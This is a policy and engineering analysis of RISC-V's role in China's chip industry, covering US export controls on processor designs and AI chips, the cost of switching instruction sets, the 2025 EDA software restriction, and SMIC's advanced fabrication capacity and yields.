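According to Huxiu, RISC-V's Chinese supporters see a weakness in every alternative: China can't control x86, an Arm licence leaves it dependent on Arm, and a private instruction set struggles to attract software. They argue that only RISC-V might offer both independence and a large body of programs. China's industry ministry has started a programme to promote it in data centres. RISC-V may therefore become important to China, but its supporters concede that it doesn't yet have the software it needs.

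### The limits on Arm's fastest cores

US and allied governments already restrict processor designs, including some of Arm's. In December 2022, TechPowerUp (2022) relayed a Financial Times report that Alibaba could not license Arm's Neoverse V1. Arm could not sell the V1 or V2 in China, but it could sell the N1 and N2, which trade some of the V series' speed for efficiency.

Accounts differ on the legal basis for limiting China's access to Arm's advanced chip designs. Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* cites American and British rules as well as the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on technology with military uses. The Financial Times linked the limits to the new American rules of 2022. Pandaily's *Arm Neoverse Products Have Not Been "Cut Off" From Supply to China* replied that the limits had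 existed for several years.

The N2 and V2 both implement version 9 of Arm's instruction set, so ordinary programs compiled for one will generally run on the other. Governments blocked the faster design, the V2, without restricting the instruction set. They could do so because Arm owns the design and has to deliver it to each customer, so regulators can require Arm to get a license or block the delivery.

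They could treat SiFive's P870 in the same way, but not the C950, because Alibaba designed it, or an open-source core that anybody can download. The limit on Arm also did not stop Alibaba from developing a fast core, the C950, which it announced a little over three years after the reported refusal. The refusal may have encouraged this work, but Alibaba was designing RISC-V cores before then.

In 2024, CSET recommended that the US government also consider restricting licences for instruction sets and core designs if it kept controls on AI-capable CPUs. CPUs rely on both far more than AI chips do. The recommendation makes sense for Arm and x86, since a company owns each instruction set. RISC-V has no such licence to restrict, so only the part about core designs would apply.

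### CPUs that cross the thresholds for AI chips

Feldgoise argued that RISC-V might later become a threat if ordinary processors became fast enough to fall under the AI chip controls. The controls measure speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. CSET calculated TPP for CPUs from the operations each core performs per cycle, the number of cores and the clock speed.

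A hypothetical 64-core processor runs at 3 GHz, and each core has a matrix unit that does 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers. The chip does 2,048 × 64 × 3 billion, or about 393 trillion, operations per second. Multiplying 393 by the 8 bits in each number gives a TPP of about 3,150. If each core did only 256 operations per cycle without its matrix unit, the TPP would fall to about 390.

CSET concentrated on products with a TPP of at least 1,600. Whether they need a licence also depends on their performance per unit of chip area and on whether their makers sell them for data centres. The Tesla and Tachyum chips appeared to need a full licence, and CSET identified 13 Intel Xeons that might need an expedited one. It expected more CPUs to cross the threshold each year. It also expected American companies to disable the matrix units in versions for China, which the example shows would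 work, and Chinese customers to start switching to domestic processors before their supply was cut off.

CPUs have become better at AI. In August 2026, Alibaba announced that its C950 CPU had run Qwen3.8-27B without a GPU at 30 tokens per second. *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU* (钟, 2026) describes the C950 as a 64-core chip made by TSMC, which is more than Alibaba had disclosed at the launch. If each weight took up half a byte and the chip read every weight for each token, it needed to read about 400 gigabytes per second. An Nvidia Blackwell accelerator's memory delivers 20 times as much, so a CPU like this can serve a few users but is a poor substitute for an accelerator.

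The threat from RISC-V depended on China losing access to American CPUs, which has not happened. Chinese customers signed their long-term deals with Intel and AMD almost two years after CSET's warning. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Nvidia was offering them its Arm-based Vera processor, and that CPUs faced looser export controls than GPUs. One large Chinese cloud company planned to order more than 300 two-processor servers for testing. Chinese clients intended to install their first Vera chips only in data centres abroad. In November, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), but it is unclear whether this included Vera.

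Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, has argued that a ban on AI-capable CPUs would be nearly impossible to design. Limits on speed and memory bandwidth can single out a GPU, he reasons, but the same kinds of CPU run almost every application, according to Traders Union's *Arm says AI CPU export curbs to China would be hard*. Haas has a commercial interest in selling CPUs, but CSET had already reported a similar difficulty. Foundries identify AI chip designs partly by their high-bandwidth memory, which very few CPUs have.

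The government has continued to regulate by performance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a BIS rule of 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The instruction set doesn't affect this calculation, and about 3,800 of the hypothetical processors above would reach the total, if they counted as controlled chips at all.

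The same rule could affect a Chinese RISC-V server processor more directly. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. The rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer or its parent company is based in certain places. If TSMC makes the C950, Alibaba may find it harder to get the chip manufactured, and switching it to Arm or x86 would not help.

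## What it would take to replace RISC-V in a chip design

Suppose a Chinese chip company were barred from using anything connected with RISC-V, including the published specification, and complied. If its RISC-V cores only handled control, it would have to replace a small processor and its software, but it could keep nearly all the rest of the accelerator. Nvidia and the Chinese processor company Loongson have each replaced an instruction set, and their experience suggests that the work would take one or two years for a control core and almost five for a full range of server software. The 2025 US restriction on chip-design software, which lasted less than six weeks, was a greater threat to Chinese designers because every chip needs that software, whichever instruction set it uses.

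### What changes and what stays

The decoder is the circuit that reads an instruction's bits and determines what the processor should do. It has to change because each instruction set arranges the bits differently. The table shows how three instruction sets encode the same command, which adds register 1 to itself and stores the sum in register 1.

| Instruction set | Assembly | Bits |
|---|---|---|
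| RISC-V | `add x1, x1, x1` | `0000000 00001 00001 000 00001 0110011` |
| MIPS | `daddu r1, r1, r1` | `000000 00001 00001 00001 00000 101101` |
| LoongArch | `add.d r1, r1, r1` | `00000000000100001 00001 00001 00001` |

The MIPS and LoongArch encodings come from *It is a Chinese MIPS-based Arch* (anton, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN.

LoongArch's instruction format would cause a problem in a chip like Tenstorrent's, whose baby cores use the last two bits to distinguish RISC-V instructions from co-processor commands. In LoongArch's add instruction, the last five bits hold the destination register's number, so the last two can take any value. A LoongArch control core would therefore have to write its commands to the special memory address instead.

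Other circuits in the core depend on the instruction set. *LACE* (2026) uses AI agents to add new instructions to RISC-V cores, and the agents have to edit the core's decoder, control logic, data path, connection timing and verification logic. Replacing the whole instruction set would affect all of these.

The company also needs a compiler back end, the part of a compiler that is specific to one instruction set. *Large Processor Chip Model* (2025) lists four phases that every back end in the free compiler LLVM goes through. For a function that returns a + b + 3, the phases work as follows.

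1. Instruction selection chooses the commands: an add, an add with the constant 3, and a return.
2. Register allocation decides which registers hold a, b and the sum.
3. Instruction scheduling puts the commands in an order that keeps the core from waiting. Here the order is fixed, because the second add needs the result of the first.
4. Code emission writes the bits.

The rest of the compiler, which reads the programmer's C or C++ and does most of the optimisation, can stay the same.

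Verification is probably the hardest part to shorten, because software often can't fix a mistake in a finished chip. Engineers run huge numbers of test programs on a simulation of the core and compare the results with those of a reference model of the instruction set. A new instruction set needs a new model and new tests. A company that buys a proven core avoids most of this work, but it still has to test the connections between the core and the rest of the accelerator.

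| Part of the accelerator | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Decoder and control logic | Redesign, or buy a finished core |
| Compiler back end | Write, or switch to an existing one |
| Debugger | Adapt to the new registers and to the new way of stopping the core |
| Firmware | Recompile, and rewrite any parts in assembly |
| Verification | Repeat for the core and its connections |
| Matrix engine | Keep |
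| HBM and on-chip memory | Keep |
| Links between chips | Keep |
| Operator libraries | Keep the commands for the arithmetic units, recompile the code that sends them |

Operator libraries contain the programs for steps such as matrix multiplication and softmax. The programmers who write them spend much of their effort splitting matrices into tiles and keeping the matrix engine busy, and most of that work can be kept when the control core is replaced. If the RISC-V cores also do vector work or all of the arithmetic, much more of this code has to change.

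### Nvidia's move from Falcon to RISC-V

Nvidia's GPUs used to rely on small processors called Falcons for control. Nvidia had designed both the processor and its instruction set. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) reports a talk by Frans Sijstermans, an Nvidia vice president, on how the company replaced them. The Falcon was a 32-bit processor and Nvidia needed a 64-bit one. After comparing the alternatives, it began moving to RISC-V in 2016. (TechSpot, like CSIS, dates the change to 2015.)

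The new cores manage power, security, memory set-up, video and the links between chips. The most important is the GPU System Processor. Nvidia's driver on the host used to set the GPU's control registers one by one, but now sends higher-level commands to this processor, which translates them. The first GPUs with a RISC-V version were the Turing generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024*. Nvidia launched Turing in 2018, two or three years after starting the programme, so that is how long it took to put a RISC-V core in a central role.

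Nvidia replaced its Falcon cores gradually, adding RISC-V cores to new products while it phased out the Falcons. A typical Nvidia chip now has 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, and the company shipped more than a billion of these cores in 2024. It had shipped about 3 billion Falcons in ten years.

More than 30 control applications share one set of software, including the start-up code, operating system and libraries, so Nvidia doesn't have to port these separately for each one. Nvidia also added a private extension for 2-kilobyte blocks of memory that made its older software run 50 per cent faster. This suggests that it carried over a good deal of Falcon-era code instead of rewriting it.

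Nvidia's experience shows that a company can change its control cores while still selling GPUs, and that its customers may hardly notice. The Falcon's long life also shows that a private instruction set can be good enough for control. But Nvidia chose when to switch and could run both kinds of core side by side. It was also moving to RISC-V, which had free compilers, whereas a Chinese company leaving RISC-V would lose them. The billion cores measure Nvidia's sales, not the number of engineers the change required.

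### Loongson's move from MIPS to LoongArch

Loongson used to make processors with the American instruction set MIPS, but in 2021 it introduced its own, LoongArch. According to Aufranc in CNX Software, Loongson argued that foreign manufacturers use instruction sets to control the market, and that other companies need their "authorization" to make compatible processors.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
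| 2021 | Loongson introduces LoongArch |
| Mid-2022 | Linux 5.19 includes basic support |
| September 2022 | The GCC compiler, the standard C library and the Go language support it; LLVM and Rust are still in progress |
| January 2023 | LLVM can compile Linux and the Chromium browser |
| Around the end of 2025 | Debian, a major version of Linux, makes it an official architecture |

*LoongArch* (Chen and Wang, 2022), by two of the developers who maintain Linux for Loongson's processors, describes the earliest ports as copies of MIPS code with the names replaced. For example, the label for Linux's rough measure of processor speed changed from BogoMIPS to "BogoLOONGARCH". Chen and Wang say that Loongson's engineers rushed this work for non-technical reasons.

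The developers later redesigned the interfaces between firmware, Linux and ordinary programs, and modelled the new ones largely on RISC-V's. Programs built for the old interfaces, which the developers call the "old world", therefore don't run normally on "new world" systems, which use the new ones. Some early laptops might never receive new firmware, and in September 2022 Chen and Wang were still discussing whether to support them.

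An accelerator company could avoid most of these problems in its control cores, because it writes all of their software and can update everything together. It would mainly need a compiler, and Loongson's took about a year. Weining proposed the LLVM back end for it, and a year later, by January 2023, the back end passed all of LLVM's own tests (Weining 2023, *Promoting the LoongArch backend from experimental to official*). One reviewer objected that the test machine had been stable for only ten days, when a couple of months would be more usual, but did not insist.

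Weining thanked nine people outside Loongson by name, in addition to the company's own LLVM team. This weakly suggests that a back end doesn't need hundreds of engineers. But Loongson had advantages that another company might lack. It had long experience with MIPS, which LoongArch resembles, and it already had a working GCC compiler when it finished the LLVM one.

### Whether AI makes the change cheaper

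The best evidence on AI comes from Google, which is making its server software run on Arm as well as x86. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 38,156 changes that Google's engineers had made for this purpose. Changes to program code accounted for only 1 per cent of the total, while 84 per cent were to files that control how Google builds, tests and releases its software. The teams had expected to spend most of their time on differences between the processors. Only 74 changes replaced x86 instructions that programmers had chosen by hand, and 12 dealt with the order in which one processor core's writes become visible to the others.

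Google also built an AI agent, CogniPort, that tries to compile a program for Arm, reads the error messages, edits the files and tries again. To test it, Google undid 245 changes that engineers had made without AI and gave the agent the resulting failures. *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) reported that it fixed 30 per cent of the failed tests. With newer models, the rate rose to 73.5 per cent by December 2026. Google has now ported about 60,000 software packages, which account for around 75 per cent of its servers' processor time.

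This is good evidence that AI reduces the work of porting firmware and host software to an instruction set that already has a compiler. But Google had several advantages: Arm's tools were mature, all the code was in one place, and automatic tests could show whether the agent had succeeded.

A company with a new instruction set first needs a compiler. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) describes a language model that was trained on existing LLVM back ends and could draft more than 60 per cent of the functions in a new one. Engineers would still have to complete and correct the drafts. One likely source of mistakes, according to *Large Processor Chip Model*, is that plain-language requirements often leave out details of the new instructions.

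*LACE* divides the circuit work among several agents. One turns a written description of an instruction, such as one that rotates the bits in a register, into basic operations. Another turns those operations into edits to a particular core, while others document the core and find the relevant code. Adding one instruction to a working core is much easier than replacing all of them. But models have improved quickly since the compiler studies, and a compiler back end today would probably take much less than the year Loongson needed. Verification time will probably fall less, because engineers still have to make sure the tests cover the important cases.

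### Four ways out

If a ban on RISC-V applied only to Americans, the cheapest response for a Chinese company would be to ignore it and keep using RISC-V. The company would already have the specification and the free tools. As Kevin Krewell told The China Project, Washington has almost no means of preventing such a company from making its own RISC-V chips.

A company that had licensed a SiFive core could switch to a Chinese one and keep most of its software. Alibaba's XuanTie family includes small cores suitable for control, some of them open source. XiangShan, an open-source project led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, aims to produce much faster processors. It is probably the fast open-source core that Huxiu described, so it is more relevant to host processors than to control cores.

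A company could **license a core from Arm**, which sells small cores with mature compilers and debuggers. Huawei used one, the Cortex-M3, in its Ascend 310. Existing limits on Arm's sales to China cover its fastest server cores, and a control core doesn't need that speed. The company would have to pay for the licence and depend on a supplier that the British or American government could restrict. It would also have less freedom to add its own instructions than with RISC-V.

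Huawei's experience suggests that a company can keep developing processors after losing access to Arm's new designs. A reader's comment on LWN's *It is a Chinese MIPS-based Arch* (2026), which is a weak source, says Huawei is still developing the older Arm versions it had licensed. Huawei does continue to develop Arm-based processors, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* reports that its plans include a Kunpeng model with 192 cores.

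A company could replace RISC-V with a private instruction set. Huawei uses one in the scalar units that direct Ascend's arithmetic, and Nvidia used one in its Falcon microcontroller. No foreign supplier can withdraw a private instruction set, and the company can design it around its own matrix engine. But the company has to write and maintain the compiler and debugger, and it can't buy a proven core.

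The smallest possible change would be to keep a RISC-V core and rearrange only the bit patterns that encode its instructions. The company would replace the decoder and the part of the compiler that emits machine code but keep almost everything else, much as Loongson's engineers first reused their MIPS code. A ban on everything derived from RISC-V would cover such a core, but outsiders would find it hard to recognise its origin.

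**LoongArch** is a Chinese instruction set that already has compilers and Linux. It includes a reduced 32-bit version that would suit a control core. The company would need Loongson's agreement and probably a core design from Loongson. For a host processor, LoongArch has much less commercial software than Arm or x86.

| Way out | Main remaining dependence | Rough time for a control core |
|---|---|---|
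| Staying with RISC-V | None for material already published | None, or a few months to replace an American core |
| Arm licence | Arm and the governments that regulate it | 6 to 12 months |
| Private instruction set | The company's own engineers | 1 to 2 years, or less with AI |
| LoongArch | Loongson | About a year |

The times are rough estimates based on the precedents. They assume a team that already designs accelerators and exclude the months a foundry needs to make the first chips. Replacing a host processor would take longer with any option that required new software. Google's move to Arm has already taken several years, even though it started with good tools.

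The engineering cost is small compared with the value of the chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a private instruction set required 50 engineers for 18 months at $200,000 each per year, or $15 million in total. T-Head shipped 265,000 accelerator cards in 2025. Spread over that many cards, the cost would be about $57 per card. Even if it were ten times as high, it would be less than $600 per card, and each card sells for thousands of dollars.

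Delay could cost the company much more. If the ban applied only to new designs, the company could keep selling its current chip and change the control cores in the next one, as Meta did between two generations of MTIA. The next chip would be late only if the new core took longer than the rest of the design. If the ban also covered chips already in production, and the company obeyed it, the company might have nothing to sell for a year or two. China's total output could fall by less than the company's, because Huawei might be able to use some of the memory and foundry capacity the company left idle.

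### The 2025 restriction on design software

All four options require electronic design automation (EDA) software. Engineers describe a circuit in a programming language, and EDA tools turn the description into logic gates, place the gates, route the wires between them and check the result. A modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, so nobody could do this by hand. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together have more than 70 per cent of the Chinese EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

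In late May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, sent letters telling all three that they needed a licence to supply EDA software to anyone in China. Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that such letters had traditionally named particular customers, whereas these covered a whole country. New sales, updates, patches and other services stopped, but Chinese companies could keep using the copies they had installed.

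The restrictions lasted about six weeks. Cadence's letter was dated 23 May (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), Synopsys received its own on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025), and BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes them as a response to China's delays in approving rare earth exports, and probably a negotiating tactic. Since designers could keep using their installed software during those weeks, the episode doesn't show how long they could have managed without American suppliers. Trivium expected a lasting ban to be disproportionately disruptive.

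A designer who lost RISC-V would have several substitutes, some of them free, but Chinese EDA tools are much less complete. When the ban ended, Tom's Hardware judged that the American and German companies' software was far more versatile than China's. Empyrean, a leading Chinese supplier, is still buying other companies to fill gaps in verification, logic optimisation, and the placement and routing of circuits, according to Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*. Analysts quoted by Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, also expected that catching up would be hard.

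Huawei has made the most visible progress. It lost access to American technology in 2019 and began working with the Chinese EDA company Phlexing that year, according to 中华网's *华为携手行芯推出“韬EDA” 推动国产芯片设计工具发展* (2026). In November 2026, Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, announced that Huawei had connected Phlexing's software with other Chinese tools and tested the combination on a real chip project. He called it the industry's first successful integration of a Chinese tool chain, as TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports.

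Phlexing's two tools do specialised checks near the end of the process. GloryEX calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of the wires, which affect how fast signals travel. GloryBolt checks that every part of the chip receives a stable power supply. 凤凰网's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026) reports that Huawei and Phlexing added 27 functions to their products in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plan 30 more in 2027. The two companies took seven years to produce a connected set of tools, which they are still extending, while Loongson got a working LLVM back end in about one year.

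Most Chinese companies can buy the foreign tools again. In October 2026, shortly after agreeing to develop a chip-design model with OpenAI, Synopsys disclosed that it was exploring similar partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). The main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the BIS rule of November 2026 concern chips, data centres and foundries' customers. None of them is a new licence requirement for design software.

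## Chip fabrication as a limit on Chinese accelerators

A Chinese company that has designed an accelerator may still be unable to get enough of them made. Export controls prevent TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that manufactures Nvidia's chips, from making them, and prevent SMIC, China's largest foundry, from buying the best lithography machines. SMIC therefore probably gets fewer working dies from a wafer than TSMC would, and those dies do less computing per watt. In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied heavily on dies that TSMC had made for another Chinese customer, Sophgo, which is known for its RISC-V processors. The rules BIS has written since then depend on a chip's manufacturing process, transistor count and designer, and apply equally to every instruction set.

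### From wafers to accelerators

A foundry prints a grid of identical dies on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, then tests them and discards the faulty ones. The yield is the share that work. A packaging company joins the good dies to memory, and some of the finished packages fail too. Foundries state their capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers they begin processing each month. The output of one wafer is:

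`accelerators = dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator`

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950 has two computing dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of this size, using a common approximation for a die of A square millimetres, 70,700/A − 942/√(2A). Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives 177, but rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a disc.

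SMIC does not publish its yields. In the simplest model, defects land at random, and the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre Kirin phone dies work, which would make D 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies this figure to the two latest Ascend chips, with the 80 per cent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for older ones.

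| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die (mm²) | 665 | 400 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Accelerators per wafer | 6 | 20 |

A 40 per cent reduction in die area more than triples the number of accelerators per wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. TSMC reportedly manufactured many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

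The same calculation shows that changing the control core would have little effect on fabrication. If Huawei had to use a different core that made the 950's die 1 per cent larger, it would get about 2 per cent fewer working dies from each wafer.

### Printing small circuits without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a coated wafer, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. China can't buy them, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light. A single DUV exposure can print lines roughly 80 nanometres apart.

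SMIC can use multipatterning to print closely spaced lines in more than one pass. For lines 40 nanometres apart, it can print and etch every other line, coat the wafer again, and print the remaining lines in the gaps. Finer patterns need more than two passes.

Each extra pass takes machine time, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers. It can also cause defects, because neighbouring wires may touch if the second set of lines lands a few nanometres too far to one side. In a hypothetical process with 20 extra passes, each ruining 1 per cent of the dies, about 82 per cent would survive (0.99²⁰).

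Multipatterning is good enough for 7-nanometre-class chips, and TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also used DUV. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say that a model of DUV machine that China could still import is fully capable of making such chips. They think it could probably make more advanced ones if the buyer ignored the cost or the government subsidised it.

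SMIC's 5-nanometre chips may be expensive. According to a forecast in a Korean news report reposted on SemiWiki's forum, SMIC's process would have a yield of about 30 per cent and a price 50 per cent above TSMC's. If TSMC got a 75 per cent yield from the same die, each working die from SMIC would cost 3.75 times as much (1.5 × 75/30). This is weak evidence because the forecast was made before production began and gave no die size, but better public figures are hard to find.

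SMIC's newest process in mass production is N+3. Analysts describe it as 7-nanometre or 5-nanometre class, so transistor density is a better guide than these labels. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin GPUs. SMIC's next process should be about 20 per cent denser. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead until 2030, and does not expect Chinese EUV machines before then.

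### Computing per watt

A chip uses energy each time its transistors switch. The power this takes is roughly proportional to the circuits' capacitance, the square of the voltage and the switching frequency. Newer processes usually reduce capacitance and voltage. If a new process lowered capacitance by 20 per cent and voltage by 10 per cent, the same circuit at the same speed would need 35 per cent less power (0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65). A designer could use the saving to add more arithmetic units. Without the new process, the designer has to accept a slower chip or one that uses more electricity and is harder to cool.

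A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor provides some evidence about N+3. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that SMIC had improved density but remained well behind its international rivals in efficiency. This matters for accelerators because, according to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the 950's computing dies on the same process.

Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In a 4-bit format, it reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300. The manufacturing process accounts for only part of this difference, since the B300 also has larger dies, different arithmetic circuits and a different power budget.

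Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in 2028, four times as fast as the 950. A 20 per cent gain in transistor density would still leave a 3.3-fold increase to achieve by other means. Epoch AI expects most of that to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Either change would require more wafer area per accelerator.

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another. Huawei reports that this reduced power use by 41 per cent in a 2026 phone chip, but the first Ascend to use it is not due until 2030. Stacking is difficult with large dies because they are more likely to contain defects. At the defect density used above, both dies in a stacked pair would work about half the time for Kirin phone dies, but less than 2 per cent of the time for 800-square-millimetre dies. Testing dies before joining them would avoid some of this waste.

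### How much advanced capacity China has

Published estimates of China's advanced chip production differ by a factor of about three. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (February 2026) relayed a Nikkei report that China produced fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at the 7-nanometre level or better. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues had forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called the 2025 figure conservative. Nikkei counted output while Patel and colleagues counted capacity, which may explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if a new production line were largely idle.

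The planned capacity is much larger than either estimate. Nikkei's sources said China aimed for 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and some described a target of another 500,000 by 2030. For comparison, TSMC's capacity for its newest process alone, 2-nanometre, is set to reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

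Companies other than SMIC are also opening new production lines. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can now make 7-nanometre-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is also equipping its own factories. Patel and colleagues cited reports that these might together produce more than SMIC in 2026, which would make any estimate based on SMIC alone too low. There is little public evidence that they have reached that scale.

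SMIC's utilisation and revenue figures don't show how many accelerator dies it can supply, because they cover all its processes, most of them much older than those used for accelerators. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue rose again in the third, to $3.19 billion. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the third-quarter growth to AI-related products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

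The next table shows the effect of this uncertainty if a quarter of China's advanced wafers go to the Ascend 950. The low and high totals are 20,000 and 60,000 advanced wafers a month. The yields of 20 and 60 per cent are arbitrary limits around the 35 per cent calculated earlier.

| Yield of a 950 die | Accelerators a year, low capacity | Accelerators a year, high capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 million | 2.1 million |
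| 35% | 1.2 million | 3.6 million |
| 60% | 2.1 million | 6.2 million |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 20 accelerators per wafer, this would take about 4,400 wafers a month. Only the lowest estimate in the table is below this, and Huawei could make up the difference if SMIC gave it a larger share. Epoch AI and Patel et al. conclude that high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than fabrication does.

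Patel and colleagues probably overstate how easily SMIC can supply the dies. They write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, and at an 18 per cent yield, fewer than 300,000 of those would work.

Smaller companies may be in a worse position than Huawei. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than the ability to design chips. Capacity can constrain smaller companies even if Huawei has enough dies, because SMIC may serve its largest customer first. If a company is waiting for capacity, a delay in redesigning a control core might not delay production, as long as the new design is ready before SMIC has wafers for it.

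### Sophgo and the dies from TSMC

Huawei had dies from TSMC as well as SMIC in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo in 2024. Sophgo has a real business of its own, with products that include a 64-core RISC-V server processor, although Epoch AI calls it a shell company.

The arrangement became public in October 2024, after TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo that month. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025, the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List.

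By then, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. The two estimates are reasonably consistent. At $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and 2.9 million dies would mean 58 working dies per wafer. Each wafer has room for 80 dies, so the yield would be about 72 per cent, which is believable for a process TSMC had used for years.

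At the 18 per cent yield assumed for SMIC, the same dies would have required about 200,000 wafers. If China produced a total of 20,000 advanced wafers a month, these would have taken up its entire output for ten months.

The dies were also enough to cover two years of production. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend accelerators shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one computing die, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs with two. Together these accelerators need about 2 million dies, plus some to replace those lost to packaging failures. SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, but Patel and colleagues conclude that Huawei's output would have been much lower without TSMC's.

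Sophgo's work on RISC-V had no technical role in this. The dies were Ascend designs, whose arithmetic units run Huawei's proprietary instruction set. Huawei lacked a foundry, and Sophgo could order from TSMC because it was not yet on the Entity List. A company that sold Arm processors or network chips could have served the same purpose. If the US government had banned American work on RISC-V with China in 2023, Sophgo's own processors might have suffered, but TSMC could still have made all the Ascend dies.

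Patel and colleagues believe, but don't prove, that Huawei kept using shell companies to get other chips from TSMC, including its Kunpeng 930 server processor, which they say is made on a 5-nanometre process. If they are right, Huawei has obtained Arm-based processors this way as well as accelerators.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

A foundry may not know whether the controls on AI chips apply to a chip it is making. The controls depend on performance, which can be hard to work out from the design file, and the foundry's contract with the customer may forbid it to analyse the file. BIS tried to help in October 2023 by warning that a chip probably needed a licence if it would have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors.

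BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was too weak. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine them. The Ascend 950, for example, has two dies in a package. At N+3's full density, a 400-square-millimetre die would have about 45 billion transistors, so the package would have about 90 billion.

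The new rule, often called the Foundry Due Diligence rule, took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It reversed the burden of proof. Foundries must presume that a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything finer is a controlled data-centre chip, and get a licence to export it, unless one of three conditions applies:

1. BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as authorised.
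2. The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the total number of transistors is below a limit, normally 30 billion.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

BIS chose these tests because companies can check them. A foundry knows which process it is using, and a packager can find out how many transistors the finished product contains.

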